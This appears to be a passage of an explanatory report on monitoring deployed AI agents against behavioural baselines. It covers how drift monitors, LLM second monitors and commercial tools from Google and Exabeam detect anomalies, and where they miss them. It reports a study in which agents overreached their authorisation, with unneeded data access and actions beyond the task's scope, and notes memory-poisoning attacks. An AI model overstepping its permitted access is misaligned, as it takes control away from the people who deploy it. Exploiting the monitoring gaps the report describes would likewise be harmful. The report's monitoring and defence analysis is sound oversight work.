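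The models best at completing the tasks often overreached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of runs and overreached in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick overreached in 3%, but it completed only 27%, so its low rate may mainly reflect how little it did. Overreaching was usually unnecessary, since at least one run succeeded without it on 86% of the tasks.

These rates do not measure how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting and kept those in which test models overreached. Which actions count as overreach is also partly a matter of opinion. An LLM wrote the scenarios and marked the unauthorised actions, many of which no instruction forbade. A person checked 20 of the tasks and found the permitted route sound in only 14.

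The overreach was consistent across repeated runs. For the three models that overreached most, tasks with overreach in at least one run showed it in 83% to 86% of runs on average. If such an agent handled many short tasks and its first few formed the baseline, unneeded data access would be part of its normal behaviour and its drift score would stay low. The score can also stay low when an agent is merely wrong. GPT-4o-mini's replies at each turn became more alike as its accuracy collapsed.

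A self-baseline has a better chance of detecting drift within a single long task. Excessive data access was most common between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, while agents tended to exceed the task's scope or duration between 60% and 80%. In the example log, the baseline covers only the first 17% of the rounds, so most of this behaviour would come after the baseline. However, one additional file access may not raise the drift score above the threshold.

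### After a flag

A reviewer can first check for ordinary explanations. If the agent's assignment changed when the score rose, or if the company had just installed a new model version, the flag may need no further action. If many agents' scores rose at once, the cause is probably something they share. The reviewer then has to judge whether the later behaviour is acceptable in itself, and should read some of the baseline too, because the score can also rise when a faulty agent improves.

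Restarting the agent with its original instructions and an empty history can help find the cause. The company gives the restarted copy the flagged agent's recent requests several times, to allow for ordinary variation. If the copy behaves as the agent did at the start, something in the accumulated history probably caused the change. If it behaves like the flagged agent, the model, tools or requests are more likely causes. The company should save the log first, because a reset that erases the agent's memory destroys evidence of what caused the change.

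A reset fixes only problems that come from the agent's history. In the authorization study, each repeated run started fresh, but the three models that overreached most usually did so again on the same tasks. To fix that kind of behaviour, the company would have to change the agent's permissions or instructions.

The monitor should then check that the agent still does its job, because counting only violations can miss a drop in completed tasks. When Cao and colleagues made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write a plan before acting, its rate of overreach fell from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%.

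If the agent might be spreading errors, the company can isolate it during the review. Miao and colleagues tested this by cutting flagged agents' links to the rest of the system. After three rounds of messages, attacks that planted false information in agents' memory succeeded in 7% to 10% of cases on one dataset, compared with 18% to 26% without a defence. Isolation is disruptive when the flag is wrong, so some designs use a higher threshold for taking an agent offline than for asking a person to look.

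A new baseline should come last, after somebody has accepted the changed behaviour.

The company can also have a second monitor, such as an LLM, read the content of flagged logs. Suppose all four changes in the example log are harmful. The first monitor uses the lenient threshold, which flags all four changed agents and about 14.2 unchanged ones. If the LLM then confirms 90% of the harmful cases and 10% of the others, about 3.6 correct flags and 1.4 false flags remain. Precision is 72% and recall is 90%, better than the 63% and 75% from raising the threshold.

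Adding an LLM monitor to the drift monitor would help less if the same things misled both. For example, an unchanged agent with an unusual assignment may get a high drift score and also look suspicious to the LLM. If the LLM reads only flagged logs, it will also miss most agents that were harmful from the start. Having it read a few randomly chosen unflagged logs as well gives it some chance of finding them.

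### What deployed tools do

Google uses a similar sequence in Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, fast statistical models first look for unusual sessions. A second layer analyses those sessions and explains its verdict in plain language, and a third examines individual tool calls. The system analyses logs after the agent has acted, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't block its actions.

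It looks for misuse of tools, abuse of privileges, failures that spread between agents, excessive use of resources, and "rogue" agents that abandon their role or instructions. Most of these categories describe a kind of problem rather than a change from earlier behaviour. The overview does not specify whether the first layer compares an agent with its own past, other agents or a general standard. It also reports no recall or false-alarm rate.

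Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. It produces no errors and breaks no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual. It could be a stocktake or the theft of a product list, and nobody can tell which from the call counts alone. Each finding from Google's tool includes a severity level and recommended actions, and appears on the company's security dashboard for a person to assess. Google is also working on letting customers describe their own anomalies and test the descriptions on past traffic, which would help them estimate the number of false alarms in advance.

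A separate Google product needs no baseline. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for specific threats, such as a command that searches for passwords or private keys. These can catch an agent that has been compromised since its first round, but only if one of the detectors covers what it does.

Other companies do advertise baselines. The security firm Exabeam claims to build baselines of normal activity for both people and AI agents, and to score and explain departures from them. Its listed signals include an agent's first use of a tool and a sudden rise in blocked prompts. First use is easy to explain, but it needs a long baseline to be a reliable signal. If an unchanged agent uses a certain tool in 5% of its calls, there is a 60% chance that the tool does not appear in the first ten. It will then probably appear in the next 50, so a monitor with a ten-call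 baseline has about a 55% chance of raising a false alarm in those 50 calls from this tool alone.

Practitioners tend to be cautious about what an alarm means. *Day 22｜行為異常告警* (Fngi, 2026), a blog post on monitoring agents with Google's tools, recommends comparing each agent with its own previous 7 or 14 days. Such a rolling baseline can miss slow drift. The post treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault, and suggests a daily summary instead of waking an engineer at night. Some vendors want to automate the response as well. *Monte Carlo Data launches Bayes, an AI agent* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a product that monitors and fixes other agents. Such fixes need high precision, as do the automatic corrections at Meta.

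It is hard to know how many companies use baselines for agents. The available figures come from a survey by Abnormal AI, a vendor with an interest in the answer, since it extended its own behavioural detection to agents in September 2026 (Blake, 2026, *Abnormal AI Expands Detection to AI Agents and Cloud*). *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about half of the respondents said their organisations kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Nearly half rated their organisations as not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated them as very or extremely effective. Few chose a rating in between, which suggests that respondents may have understood the question quite differently.

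One security chief in the same article describes AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic from such an agent but struggle to work out which agent produced it. An agent created for a single short job may also finish before it has a usable baseline, so the team would have to compare it with earlier agents that did the same job or with a list of what it was allowed to do.
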